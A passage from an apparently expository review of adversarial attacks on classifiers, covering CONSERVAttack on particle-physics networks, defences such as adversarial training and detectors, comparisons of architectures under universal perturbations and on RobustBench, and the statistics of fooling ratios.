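The weights α and β were 4 and 1 for the Higgs task and 6.5 and 1 for the jet task. The formula doesn't reward misclassification, which results only from the direction of the changes. The attack goes through the dataset ten times, skips a feature if every possible change would disturb the statistics too much, and by default makes no further changes to an event once the classifier gets it wrong. It doesn't limit how far a single event may move.

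Bechtle and colleagues ran the attack ten times on each task, training a new network each time. The mean fooling ratio, measured as the rate of label changes, was 0.89 on the Higgs task and 0.675 on the jet task. On the Higgs task, D_JS stayed below 0.02 in all but one run and Δ_F stayed below 0.2. On the jet task, D_JS averaged 0.045 and Δ_F averaged 0.182.

Whether those changes would go unnoticed depends on how much data there is to compare. Bechtle and colleagues set no threshold and judged the plots by eye, but a rough calculation is possible. When a physicist compares two histograms of n events each, a shift of size D_JS adds about 4n·D_JS² to the χ² statistic. With the 200 bins that the attack used, chance alone gives a χ² of about 199, give or take 20. A D_JS of 0.02 adds 16 if n is 10,000, which is within that chance variation, but 160 if n is 100,000, which would be obvious. The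 jet task's 0.045 adds 81 and 810, so it should stand out even in the smaller sample. Coarser bins and allowances for systematic uncertainty would make the changes harder to detect.

The correlations are harder to judge because Δ_F combines so many of them. With 87 features, a value of 0.182 could come from a change of about 0.02 in every correlation or from much larger changes in a few.

CONSERVAttack can also make the features of a Higgs event contradict each other in ways that no histogram would reveal. Of the 30 features, 17 are basic measurements and the other 13 are calculated from them. One of the 13 is the ratio of two particles' momenta. If the momenta are 40 and 50 units, the ratio must be 0.8, but CONSERVAttack treats it as a separate feature and may change it to 1.1 while leaving the momenta alone. No collision could produce such an event, and a rule like those Nishad and colleagues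 use would reject it.

### A two-feature example

To show how the attack works, Bechtle and colleagues created a synthetic dataset with two features. Signal events cluster around the centre, and background events form a ring around them. The attack altered only background events, and the fooling ratio was 0.354. Many of the events it moved to the centre came from near the axes. Such an event already has one feature close to zero, so the attack has to change only the other.

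The histograms had visibly changed even at this lower ratio. Bechtle and colleagues attributed both results to the number of features, since an attack that can alter only two features must change each of them more. The one-sided design may also have contributed, because with the signal events fixed, nothing could move outwards to balance the background events moving in.

### Transferred attacks and defences

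The ratio of 0.89 comes from a white-box attack. Bechtle and colleagues argue that a transfer attack is more realistic, because a flaw in a simulation wouldn't be tailored to one network's parameters. When they tested altered Higgs events on separately trained copies of the network, the average ratio was about 0.7. This average includes each network's ratio on the events designed to fool it. If those made up a tenth of the tests and had a ratio of about 0.9, the average for the transferred attacks alone would be about 0.68.

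They then tried two defences. One was adversarial training, in which they repeatedly added altered events to the training data. This lowered the fooling ratio to about 0.2, or to 0.15 when they took the best of the ten rounds for each network, a choice that favours the defence.

The other defence was a detector, a second network trained to tell altered events from clean ones. Bechtle and colleagues calculated a corrected fooling ratio, which excludes the altered events that the detector caught from the count of successful attacks. On the Higgs task, this ratio was between 0.05 and 0.08. On the two-feature example, the detector caught 56.8 per cent of altered events, which reduced the ratio from 0.354 to 0.153, or 0.354 × (1 − 0.568).

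The corrected ratio does not count the clean events that a detector rejects by mistake. In the two-feature example, the detector wrongly flagged 21 per cent of clean events. On the jet task, it accepted about 80 per cent of clean events at a strict threshold. Discarding every flagged event would therefore lower the ratio but also remove some good data.

Neither test used an attack adapted to the defence. For adversarial training, the test events came from attacks on the original networks, before any retraining. For the detector, they came from attacks on other copies of the classifier, made without regard to a detector. An adaptive attack could add the detector's score to the loss and search for changes that fool both the classifier and the detector. Earlier defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which suggests that the ratios would rise again, perhaps by a lot. Bechtle and colleagues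 say that networks truly robust to white-box attacks are very hard to build. The corrected ratios are therefore estimates for errors that happen to resemble the training attacks, not for the worst case.

### Stricter measures and smaller datasets

The correlations in Δ_F are Pearson correlations, which capture only straight-line relations. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and y is always x², the Pearson correlation is zero even though x determines y completely. An attack could destroy that relation without affecting Δ_F. Bechtle and colleagues therefore tried replacing Pearson correlation with distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent.

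The ratio fell, as expected, because many changes that preserve the straight-line relations disturb the others. But distance correlation compares every event with every other, and recalculating it for each possible change took so much computation that they used only 1,000 altered test events. To separate the effect of the smaller set from that of the stricter measure, they also ran the Pearson version on a set of the same size. Its ratio was well below its ratio on the full dataset, and the distance correlation version had a substantially lower ratio still. The two versions also used different step sizes and weights, so the stricter measure may not explain the whole gap.

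A smaller dataset would make the attack harder because each change uses up far more of the D_JS that the attack allows. In a set of n events, moving one event from one bin to another changes each of the two bins' shares of the events by 1/n. With 30 equally full bins, as in a rough version of this experiment, that adds about 0.003 to the feature's D_JS if n is 1,000, but only 0.00003 if n is 100,000.

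This part of the fall comes from how the attack measures its changes. In a small dataset, histograms also differ more by chance, so a physicist would overlook a bigger shift. The χ² calculation above shows this, since the same D_JS stands out less when n is small. An attack that measured its changes against sampling noise would have more freedom in a small dataset than in a large one. A low ratio from a small test set is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is robust.

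### Is a high ratio an upper bound on simulation error?

In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, Flek and colleagues raise the main objection to these high ratios, including those from their own group's earlier attacks. The altered events may be mathematically possible but unlike anything a detector or a flawed simulation would produce. If so, a ratio of 0.89 is weak evidence about the error in a real measurement.

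The usual reply is that the ratio is an upper bound on how much harm realistic errors could do. The argument goes back to Nachman and Shimmin (2019), who in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics* imagined a demon that confuses the classifier as much as possible by altering each collision before the detector records it. They accept that no such demon exists, but argue that if a classifier withstands it, physicists can safely ignore accidental errors of the same kind. If the classifier doesn't, the damage is only a "(potentially weak) upper bound" on the effect of realistic errors, and a reason to look more closely.

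Their test shows why standard checks might miss such an error. They trained a network to make signal jets look like background while leaving the mass and momentum of background jets almost unchanged. They constrained only the background because physicists typically validate the simulation outside the region where they expect a signal, and keep that region hidden until the analysis is final. In the validation region, the altered events agreed well with the original simulation, with χ² values of 25.0 for momentum and 37.8 for mass, where chance would give about 40.

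Bechtle and colleagues tried a similar split on the Higgs task. They constrained the attack on events below a certain mass, where background dominates, and left it unconstrained above that mass. The fooling ratio was close to 1 in the unconstrained region, as expected, and nearly 0.8 overall. The overall ratio therefore depends partly on how many events lie above that mass.

They propose using the corrected ratio as an alarm. If the ratio is no larger than the uncertainties physicists already account for, and the detector flags similar shares of real and simulated events, the analysis needs no additional uncertainty. Otherwise, physicists should look for a neglected source of error and, if they find none, consider adding an uncertainty.

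For a ratio to be an upper bound, the attack must be able to make every change that a real error could make, and it must find nearly the worst combination of them. CONSERVAttack makes whichever single change looks best at each step, so it can miss better combinations, and the ratio it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. The corrected ratio is an even weaker bound because the attack did not account for the defences. A corrected ratio of 0.05 therefore can't show that unexamined errors affect at most 5 per cent of events.

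Conversely, a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier is fragile. The swapping example shows that constraints on a pooled dataset allow a ratio near 100 per cent for any classifier that puts half of the events in each class. A bound of 100 per cent is true but doesn't distinguish a fragile classifier from a sound one.

Bechtle and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether real data contain events like these. When they ran their jet detector on real collisions from 2012, it accepted nearly the same share as in simulation, though the results varied more between training runs. This suggests that the simulation doesn't contain many errors resembling the attack. The test can't rule out other kinds of errors, because the detector never learned to recognise them.

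Tightening the constraints until the altered events are hard to dismiss answers the objection more directly. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, Flek and colleagues keep their limits based on measurement uncertainty and also require that the shifts have no preferred direction and that the histograms and correlations stay the same. For the task of separating top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs, a network trained to tell altered signal events from the originals did no better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.495. The fooling ratio under these constraints was 2 to 3 per cent.

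## Are some classifier architectures harder to fool than others?

A network's architecture is the number and kinds of layers it has and how they connect. Training sets the parameters, so two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in how easily an attack fools them. A fair comparison of architectures keeps the training, data and attack the same, but comparisons often change at least one.

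### Universal perturbations on six networks

In their 2016 study of universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made an early comparison by attacking six ImageNet networks. All six were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across an image to pick out local patterns. The researchers used an ℓ∞ limit of 10, and then an ℓ2 limit of 2,000, which is about 4 per cent of a typical image's ℓ2 norm. The table shows how often perturbations computed from 10,000 images changed each network's predictions.

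| Network | ℓ∞ limit 10 | ℓ2 limit 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

VGG-19 looks the hardest to fool under the ℓ∞ limit, and *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) cites the study for that conclusion. Under the ℓ2 limit, GoogLeNet has the lowest fooling ratio, and VGG-16, which has the second lowest under ℓ∞, has the highest.

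These are label-change rates, so they include images that the networks initially got wrong. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks* reports clean accuracies of 69.8 per cent for its copy of GoogLeNet and 78.3 per cent for ResNet-152. If the ℓ∞ patterns changed all the initially wrong predictions, the strict fooling ratios would be about 70 and 80 per cent, and the gap between the networks would be twice that in the table.

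The number of images used to compute the pattern also matters. With only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the pattern for GoogLeNet still changed more than 30 per cent of predictions. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, used no images. They fed the pattern into the network and adjusted it to make the average output of every convolutional layer as large as possible, so that it would overwhelm whatever those layers detect in a real picture. At the same ℓ∞ limit, this changed 81.6 per cent of predictions by VGG-F, 56.4 per cent by GoogLeNet and 43.6 per cent by VGG-19. The gap between VGG-F and VGG-19 is 38 percentage points for an attacker with no images, compared with 16 for one with 10,000.

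Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the success of a single pattern to a regularity in the decision boundaries. They computed the smallest class-changing perturbation for many images and found that most lay within a small set of directions. On CaffeNet, a random perturbation of ℓ2 length 2,000 changed only 10 per cent of predictions, while a random perturbation restricted to the 100 main directions changed 38 per cent. Different architectures seem to share some of these weaknesses, since the ℓ∞ pattern computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53 per cent of predictions on each of the other five networks.

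### How the ranking depends on the attack

*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) tabulates results for seven ways of computing universal perturbations. The 2016 method fools ResNet-152 more often than GoogLeNet, at 84.0 per cent against 78.9. GAP, which trains a second network to produce the perturbation, appears to do the reverse, with 59.2 per cent on ResNet-152 and 82.7 per cent on GoogLeNet.

The GAP figures are less reliable than they look. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) measured the 82.7 per cent on Inception-v3, a later network than GoogLeNet. A footnote explains that they set it beside the 2016 result for GoogLeNet because there was no 2016 result for Inception-v3. They gave no ℓ∞ result for ResNet-152, so the 59.2 per cent must come from elsewhere. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, correctly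 listed the 82.7 per cent under Inception-v3, but *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* put it under GoogLeNet a year later, and so did Ye and colleagues.

The ranking depends on the attack, though. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several attacks on the same networks at an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, computing each pattern first from 10,000 images and then from 500. SPGD applies projected gradient descent to the average loss over batches of images, and SGA is a version with steadier gradient estimates. DM-UAP, their own attack, computes the pattern against slightly altered copies of the network and the images, so that the pattern depends less on the details of either.

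| Attack | ResNet-152, 10,000 images | GoogLeNet, 10,000 images | ResNet-152, 500 images | GoogLeNet, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 57.4% | 55.0% | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| GAP | 73.8% | 80.2% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| SPGD | 90.3% | 86.1% | 18.9% | 55.4% |
| SGA | 92.9% | 88.5% | 43.0% | 68.1% |
| DM-UAP | 92.9% | 93.3% | 83.9% | 88.1% |

With 10,000 images, SPGD fools ResNet-152 more often than GoogLeNet, and GAP does the opposite. With 500 images, both rankings reverse. SPGD's fooling ratio on ResNet-152 is only 18.9 per cent, but DM-UAP's is 83.9 per cent with the same number of images, so the low ratio from SPGD does not show that the network is robust.

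Even the 2016 method gives different rankings when different teams run it. All three runs in this table used 10,000 images and the same ℓ∞ limit.

| Network | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Deng and Karam | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 84.8% | 75.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 86.6% | 74.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 77.0% | 57.4% |

ResNet-152 was the easiest of these four networks to fool in 2016, but in both later runs the two VGG networks were easier. The teams may have used separately trained copies of each network or stopped the search at different points. Deng and Karam stopped after five passes through the images for the VGG and ResNet networks, and after ten for GoogLeNet.

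Stronger attacks narrow the gaps. Ye and colleagues' own attack, FG-UAP, alters images so that their features in the network's last layer before the class scores differ as much as possible from those of the originals. It changed between 91.5 and 98.5 per cent of predictions on six convolutional networks. The figure for VGG-19, apparently the most resilient network in 2016, was 97.8 per cent. Attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image can fool networks even more often, so when fooling ratios are this close to 100 per cent, differences between undefended networks mostly reflect how well a particular attack suits each one.

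### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels. Ye and colleagues concluded that transformers are harder to fool than convolutional networks. FG-UAP changed 83.5 per cent of predictions by DeiT-S, a small transformer, and 96.4 per cent of those by ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size.

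Whether a larger transformer looks safer also depends on the attack. Cosine-UAP, an older attack, scored 81.1 per cent on DeiT-S and 69.3 per cent on the larger DeiT-B, while FG-UAP scored 83.5 per cent on DeiT-S and 85.6 per cent on DeiT-B.

Transfer attacks make transformers look harder to fool than they are. Patterns computed for convolutional networks changed only 13 to 15 per cent of the predictions of DeiT-B, a transformer, while the pattern computed for DeiT-B changed 33 to 57 per cent of predictions by convolutional networks.

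DeiT and ResNet networks are also usually trained differently. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 comparison in which Bai and colleagues removed this difference by training ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with the same optimiser, settings and random alterations to the training images. The two networks then resisted projected gradient descent, AutoAttack and textured patches placed on the image about equally well. The transformer, DeiT-S, was still more accurate on images changed in other ways, such as corrupted or stylised ones, and after further tests Bai and colleagues attributed this advantage to its architecture.

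State-space models such as Mamba, a newer alternative, process the patches in sequence and carry forward a running summary instead of comparing every patch with every other. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compares Mamba with standard attention and linear attention, an approximation that needs less computation. Standard attention classified images most accurately, with Mamba second. The robustness tests used sketches and other unusual images, not attacks, so they don't provide a fooling ratio. They are a poor substitute for one, because in Bai and colleagues' comparison the transformer did better on unusual images but was no harder to attack.

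### Architecture and training on RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard gives a broader view of how training and architecture affect robustness, because it lists the same architectures several times with different training. Most entries are adversarially trained networks. For CIFAR images, the ℓ∞ limit on perturbations is 8/255.

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with 94 layers, each 16 times the usual width. It was trained with 300 million synthetic images and has a clean accuracy of 93.7 per cent and a robust accuracy of 73.7 per cent, which gives a fooling ratio of 21.3 per cent. The second entry, MeanSparse, is the same network with an added step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. MeanSparse's accuracy was 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack but 73.1 per cent under a stronger attack, so the added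 step didn't improve on the original network.

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. The table gives eight of RobustBench's 38 entries for it, with fooling ratios calculated from the two accuracies. XCiT-L12 is a transformer and the others are convolutional.

| Architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 method | 60.9% | 30.0% | 50.7% |
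| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 method, extra data | 69.2% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2021 method, 1 million synthetic images | 56.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2021 method, 1 million synthetic images | 62.4% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 method, 1 million synthetic images | 63.6% | 34.6% | 45.5% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2022 method, extra data | 70.8% | 35.1% | 50.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2023 method, 50 million synthetic images | 72.6% | 38.8% | 46.6% |
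| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 method, 50 million synthetic images | 75.2% | 42.7% | 43.3% |

Larger networks have higher robust accuracy in these entries, but training makes at least as much difference. With the 2021 method, robust accuracy is 6.1 points higher for the largest network than for the smallest. Extra data under the 2020 method raises the robust accuracy of the largest network, WideResNet-70-16, by 6.9 points, and the difference between its worst and best training is 12.6 points. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 with 2023 training also has higher robust accuracy than WideResNet-70-16 with any of the earlier training.

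The transformer has a slightly higher robust accuracy than the WideResNet-70-16 from 2021. It also has a higher fooling ratio, because it classifies more inputs correctly before the attack and the attack changes a larger share of those answers to wrong ones. The two models' training differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of using a transformer.

Convolutional networks and transformers both do well on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) considered the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench as of February 2025, which included ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein propose one training scheme that works for both kinds. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) describes larger models and more training images,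 rather than a particular design, as the promising routes to robustness.

The 2016 study gave an early sign that training could matter as much as architecture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues briefly retrained VGG-F with universal perturbations added to about half of the images, then computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained network. The fooling ratio fell from 93.7 to 76.2 per cent, a drop of 17.5 points, compared with a spread of 15.9 points across their six architectures. After a second round of retraining, the ratio rose to 80.0 per cent.

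### Three architectures in particle physics

In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, Flek and colleagues attack three architectures and propose a reason why some are easier to fool than others. Each network has its own task:

- A dense network, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, separates top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs.
- A graph network separates jets that began as quarks from jets that began as gluons. It treats the charged-particle tracks in a jet as points and links each one to its nearest neighbours.
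- A transformer decides whether an event's missing transverse energy is above or below 60 GeV (a unit of energy). This quantity is the imbalance in momentum across the beam, which can reveal an invisible particle such as a neutrino.

The attack is projected gradient descent on a modified loss:

L_attack = L_CE − λ₁χ² − λ₂⟨z²⟩.

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, and χ² measures the change in the features' histograms. Here z is the shift in a feature divided by its measurement uncertainty σ, and ⟨z²⟩ is the average of z² over features and events. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5 for the first two networks. The attack's objective therefore rises when the classifier makes errors and falls when the histograms change visibly or the features shift far. The attack also multiplies the length of each step by exp(−z²/2), so a feature that has already moved by two standard deviations takes steps 14 per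 cent as long as at the start. Projection keeps every feature within three standard deviations of its original value.

| | Dense network | Graph network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 7,000 | about 100,000 | about 400,000 |
| Inputs | 12 measurements | up to 50 tracks, 6 features each | all tracks, 4 features each |
| Simulated examples | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Main uncertainties (one σ) | momentum 2%, angles 0.1% | momentum 2%, angles 0.1% | momentum 4% in two directions, 0.1% in the third |
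| Attack steps | 20 of size 0.04 | 20 of size 0.04 | 15 of size 0.02 |
| Loss of signal efficiency | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |
| Loss of area under the ROC curve | 0.027 ± 0.001 | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 0.010 ± 0.004 |

Flek and colleagues put the fooling ratio at 2 to 3 per cent across the three tasks but give no separate figure for each network. Any ranking has to rely on the two kinds of loss in the table, which are net changes in performance. (CONSERVAttack's much higher ratios come from different networks and looser limits, so they don't help to compare these three.)

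The smallest network, the dense one, lost the most. Flek and colleagues argue that this is mainly because it depends heavily on a few dominant measurements, so shifting those does direct damage, and not because it has fewer parameters. The other two networks base their decisions on many tracks, so a small change to any one track has less effect.

### Does the explanation hold up?

The evidence that the dense network is more sensitive is weaker than it looks in the table. Its loss of signal efficiency differs from those of the other two networks by less than 1.5 times the combined error. The difference in area under the ROC curve is clearer, but the networks started with different scores. Guessing scores 0.5, so the dense network, at 0.842, started 0.342 above guessing and lost 7.9 per cent of that margin. The graph network lost 5.9 per cent of its margin and the transformer 6.0 per cent,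 with errors of about 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points respectively. These errors are large enough to account for most of the gap between the dense network and the other two.

Flek and colleagues also ran a second attack on the dense network, based on Carlini and Wagner's method. The loss of signal efficiency rose from 0.020 to 0.028, while the loss of area fell from 0.027 to 0.020. Changing the attack therefore changed the loss of area by about half the difference between the dense and graph networks.

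The attack on the transformer was probably also weaker. As Flek and colleagues describe the method, each step moves a feature by at most the step size, so the total movement is at most 0.8 for the first two networks and 0.3 for the transformer. If the steps are in units of σ, neither attack could move a feature anywhere near three standard deviations.

The choice of uncertainties also limits the attack on the transformer. Missing transverse energy depends on momentum across the beam, in the x and y directions, but not along it. The attack could vary a track's x and beam-direction momentum by 4 per cent per standard deviation, but its y momentum by only 0.1 per cent. Flek and colleagues restricted y to avoid distorting the momentum balance, which left the attack little freedom in one of the two directions that determine missing transverse energy.

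Spreading a decision over many inputs protects it much less from an attack than from random errors. Independent errors largely cancel, as random noise does across the pixels of an image, but an attack can push every input in its most damaging direction.

The explanation could still be right, but it would be more convincing if all three architectures had learned the same task from the same inputs and faced an attack with the same budget. It would also need a measurement of how much each network depends on its most important features.

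### Simple rules and random errors

Flek and colleagues also compared each network with a simple set of thresholds. For example, the rule for top-quark pairs requires more than two jets, with momenta above 60 GeV for the leading jet and 40 GeV for the second. This rule lost no signal efficiency under attack. The rule for quark and gluon jets lost 0.008 ± 0.005, and the rule for missing energy lost 0.004 ± 0.003. They conclude that threshold rules are far less sensitive than neural networks, although for the last two tasks the losses of the rule and the network differ by less than 1.5 times the combined error. (The quoted errors may be too large for this comparison, because the original and altered samples contain the same events.)

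The test seems to have been easier for the rules than for the network. The attack needs gradients, which a threshold rule doesn't have, and the published procedure uses the trained network to generate the altered events, so for the rules this is a transfer attack. An attack aimed at the rule for top-quark pairs would be simple. With an uncertainty of 2 per cent and a limit of three standard deviations, it could lower a jet's momentum by 6 per cent, so it could make any passing event fail if the leading jet was between 60 and 63.8 GeV.

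The rule for quark and gluon jets also has little accuracy to lose. It keeps 57 per cent of signal jets and 51 per cent of background jets, so it is only slightly better than guessing. One of its conditions depends on the number of tracks, but the attack changes only their features. Another requires a measure of how unevenly the tracks share the momentum to be below 2.5, which is always true because that measure can't exceed 1.

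Flek and colleagues report no control with random smearing, in which each feature moves by a random amount drawn from its own uncertainty. This control would separate the effect of the attack from that of ordinary measurement error. It matters most for the dense network. In a linear classifier with 12 equally important inputs, coordinated changes are only about 3.5 times as powerful as random ones of the same size, so random errors alone might cause a noticeable part of the loss. With the graph network's 300 inputs, the factor would be about 17.

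After the dense network was retrained on a mixture of original and altered events, its signal efficiency was 0.603 on original events and 0.614 on altered ones, so the earlier loss of 0.020 had disappeared. The losses of the other two networks also became too small to distinguish from zero. For the dense network, retraining made a larger difference than the choice of architecture did. But the altered events in these tests came from the attack on the original networks, and a new attack on the retrained ones could expose other weaknesses, as happened with VGG-F in 2016.

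## How much does the choice of test inputs change the result?

Evaluators almost never run an attack on every input a classifier might meet. They test a sample, and a different sample would give a different fooling ratio. Part of the difference is chance, which shrinks as the sample grows. The other part is selection. The chosen inputs may be easier or harder to flip than the ones the classifier meets in use, and adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't correct that. (The images used to compute a universal perturbation are a separate matter, since they are part of the attack.)

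### Sampling error

Suppose an evaluator picks n correctly classified inputs at random and an attack flips a share F of them. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(F(1 − F) ÷ n). For a fooling ratio of 10 per cent on 1,000 inputs, it is 0.95 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many inputs. Only correctly classified inputs count towards n, so if the classifier is right on 60 per cent of a test set of 1,000, n is 600.

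The usual 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured ratio, which works badly for small counts. With 2 flips in 100 inputs, it runs from −0.7 to 4.7 per cent, though a ratio can't be negative. An exact interval excludes a true ratio only if it would produce a count as low as the observed one, or as high, less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If the true ratio were 7 per cent, 100 inputs would give two or fewer flips about 2.6 per cent of the time, so 7 per cent is just inside the upper end.

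| Flips | Measured ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0 to 3.0% |
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.2 to 7.0% |
| 25 of 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.6 to 3.7% |
| 200 of 10,000 | 2% | 1.7 to 2.3% |

If an attack flips none of 100 test inputs, the true fooling ratio could still be about 3 per cent. At that ratio, all 100 predictions would stay the same 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. This is compared with the full 5 per cent error probability of the confidence interval because, with no flips, the interval has only an upper limit.

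*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a study of attacks on multimodal language models, tested each attack on 100 inputs per model. It uses Wilson intervals, an approximation that stays between 0 and 100 per cent. For 2 flips in 100, the interval is 0.6 to 7.0 per cent. Against GPT-5, the study's own attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time, with an interval of 91.5 to 99.0 per cent, and a rival attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time, which is little evidence that either is stronger. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the study's attack and a variant of it beat the rivals by 44 to 61 percentage points, and 100 inputs are enough to establish a gap that large.

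### Two classifiers on the same inputs

A comparison of two classifiers on the same inputs should use a confidence interval for the difference between their fooling ratios, not a separate interval for each ratio. Some inputs lie close to the decision boundaries of both classifiers, so a sample with many such inputs raises both ratios, and this shared error cancels when one ratio is subtracted from the other.

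Suppose two classifiers get the same 1,000 inputs right. An attack flips 100 of them on the first classifier and 80 on the second, including 70 that flip on both. If the fooling ratios of 10 and 8 per cent came from independent samples, the 2-point difference would have a standard error of 1.3 points and could easily be due to chance. But because the inputs are the same, the classifiers can be compared on the 40 inputs that flip on only one of them, 30 on the first and 10 on the second. If the classifiers were equally vulnerable, each of those 40 would be equally likely to flip on either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 trials.

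This is McNemar's test. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, applies it to the outcomes for each image and corrects for making 12 comparisons, because making more comparisons raises the chance that one looks significant by luck. A reader who has only the two totals can't run the test. If the two sets of flipped inputs in the example didn't overlap, the split would be 100 to 80, which is weak evidence of a difference.

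### Repeated runs and retraining

The sample size is the number of images, even when an attack is run several times on each one. *ARMOR++* runs each attack with three random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) and takes the majority outcome for each image. For one of its datasets, it therefore calculates the intervals from 713 images, not 2,139 trials. Counting every trial would have made the intervals narrower by a factor of about 1.7, although the images would have been the same.

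Models that run as online services don't always give the same answer to the same request, which adds noise to the result. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a decision model called Jev, sent unaltered questions three times each to measure this noise. Of 2,388 answers, 4 (0.17 per cent) were wrong. The benchmark therefore counts an attack as successful only if at least two of three answers to the altered question are wrong. Two accidental errors out of three would be very rare if the errors are independent.

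Retraining the classifier adds variation that a larger test set can't reduce, because the same training procedure can produce many different networks. The amount differs greatly between studies. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that five training runs of the same network averaged 22.3 per cent accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Combined with the clean accuracies of those runs, this gives fooling ratios between 51.1 and 52.5 per cent.

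*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found far more variation in certified robustness, with a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent over ten training runs and a gap of 83 per cent between the highest and lowest values. The paper contrasts this with ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent over 50 runs in an earlier study. Certified robustness depends on how tight the proofs are as well as on the network, so the fooling ratios of those networks may have varied less. Still, a claim about a training method or an architecture needs evidence from several trained networks.

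### Easy and hard images

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effects of both chance and selection. They kept the 19,025 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. Five of the networks were convolutional and two were vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L).

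They attacked each image on each of seven networks using projected gradient descent, a version with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The two gradient-step attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 38/255, far above the 4/255 that is usual for ImageNet. They then tested the results on the other six networks, so these were transfer attacks. Each image had 42 chances to transfer per attack, one for every ordered pair of networks. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 22 per cent of these, the momentum version on 67 per cent, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 14 per cent.

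Individual images vary widely around those averages. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times out of 42, and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times. About half of the images changed class on at least one network after only random noise or a uniform shift of every pixel.

Ozbulak and colleagues found that 1,000 images was the most common sample size in the papers they surveyed, so they drew 1,000 of their own images at random, calculated the success rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also ranked the images by dividing the network's second-highest score for each by its highest. Scores of 0.98 and 0.01 give about 0.01, which indicates a confident prediction, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8. In the table, the hard tenth contains the images with the lowest values and the fragile tenth those with the highest. All figures are for projected gradient descent.

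| Computed on | Tested on | Lowest draw | Average | Highest draw | Hard tenth | Fragile tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ViT-B | 61.7% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L | AlexNet | 28.1% | 34.2% | 40.4% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet | SqueezeNet | 41.2% | 47.8% | 54.8% | 5.6% | 94.0% |

The random draws for ViT-L and ViT-B span 12.3 points, mostly because of ordinary sampling error. At a fooling ratio of 67.2 per cent, the standard error for 1,000 images is 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws typically lie almost four standard errors from the average, so chance alone should produce a range of about 11 points. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude from the draws that even random sampling can produce conflicting results, but two research teams that each drew one sample would get results within about 4 points of each other 95 per cent of the time.

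The gap between the hard and fragile tenths is 33 points for the pair ViT-L and ViT-B and more than 85 points for the other two pairs, which chance can't explain. The fragile images also needed smaller perturbations, with an average ℓ2 length of 5.2 against 7.7 for the hard ones when ViT-B was the target. Testing AlexNet only on the hard tenth would give a ratio about a twentieth of the average.

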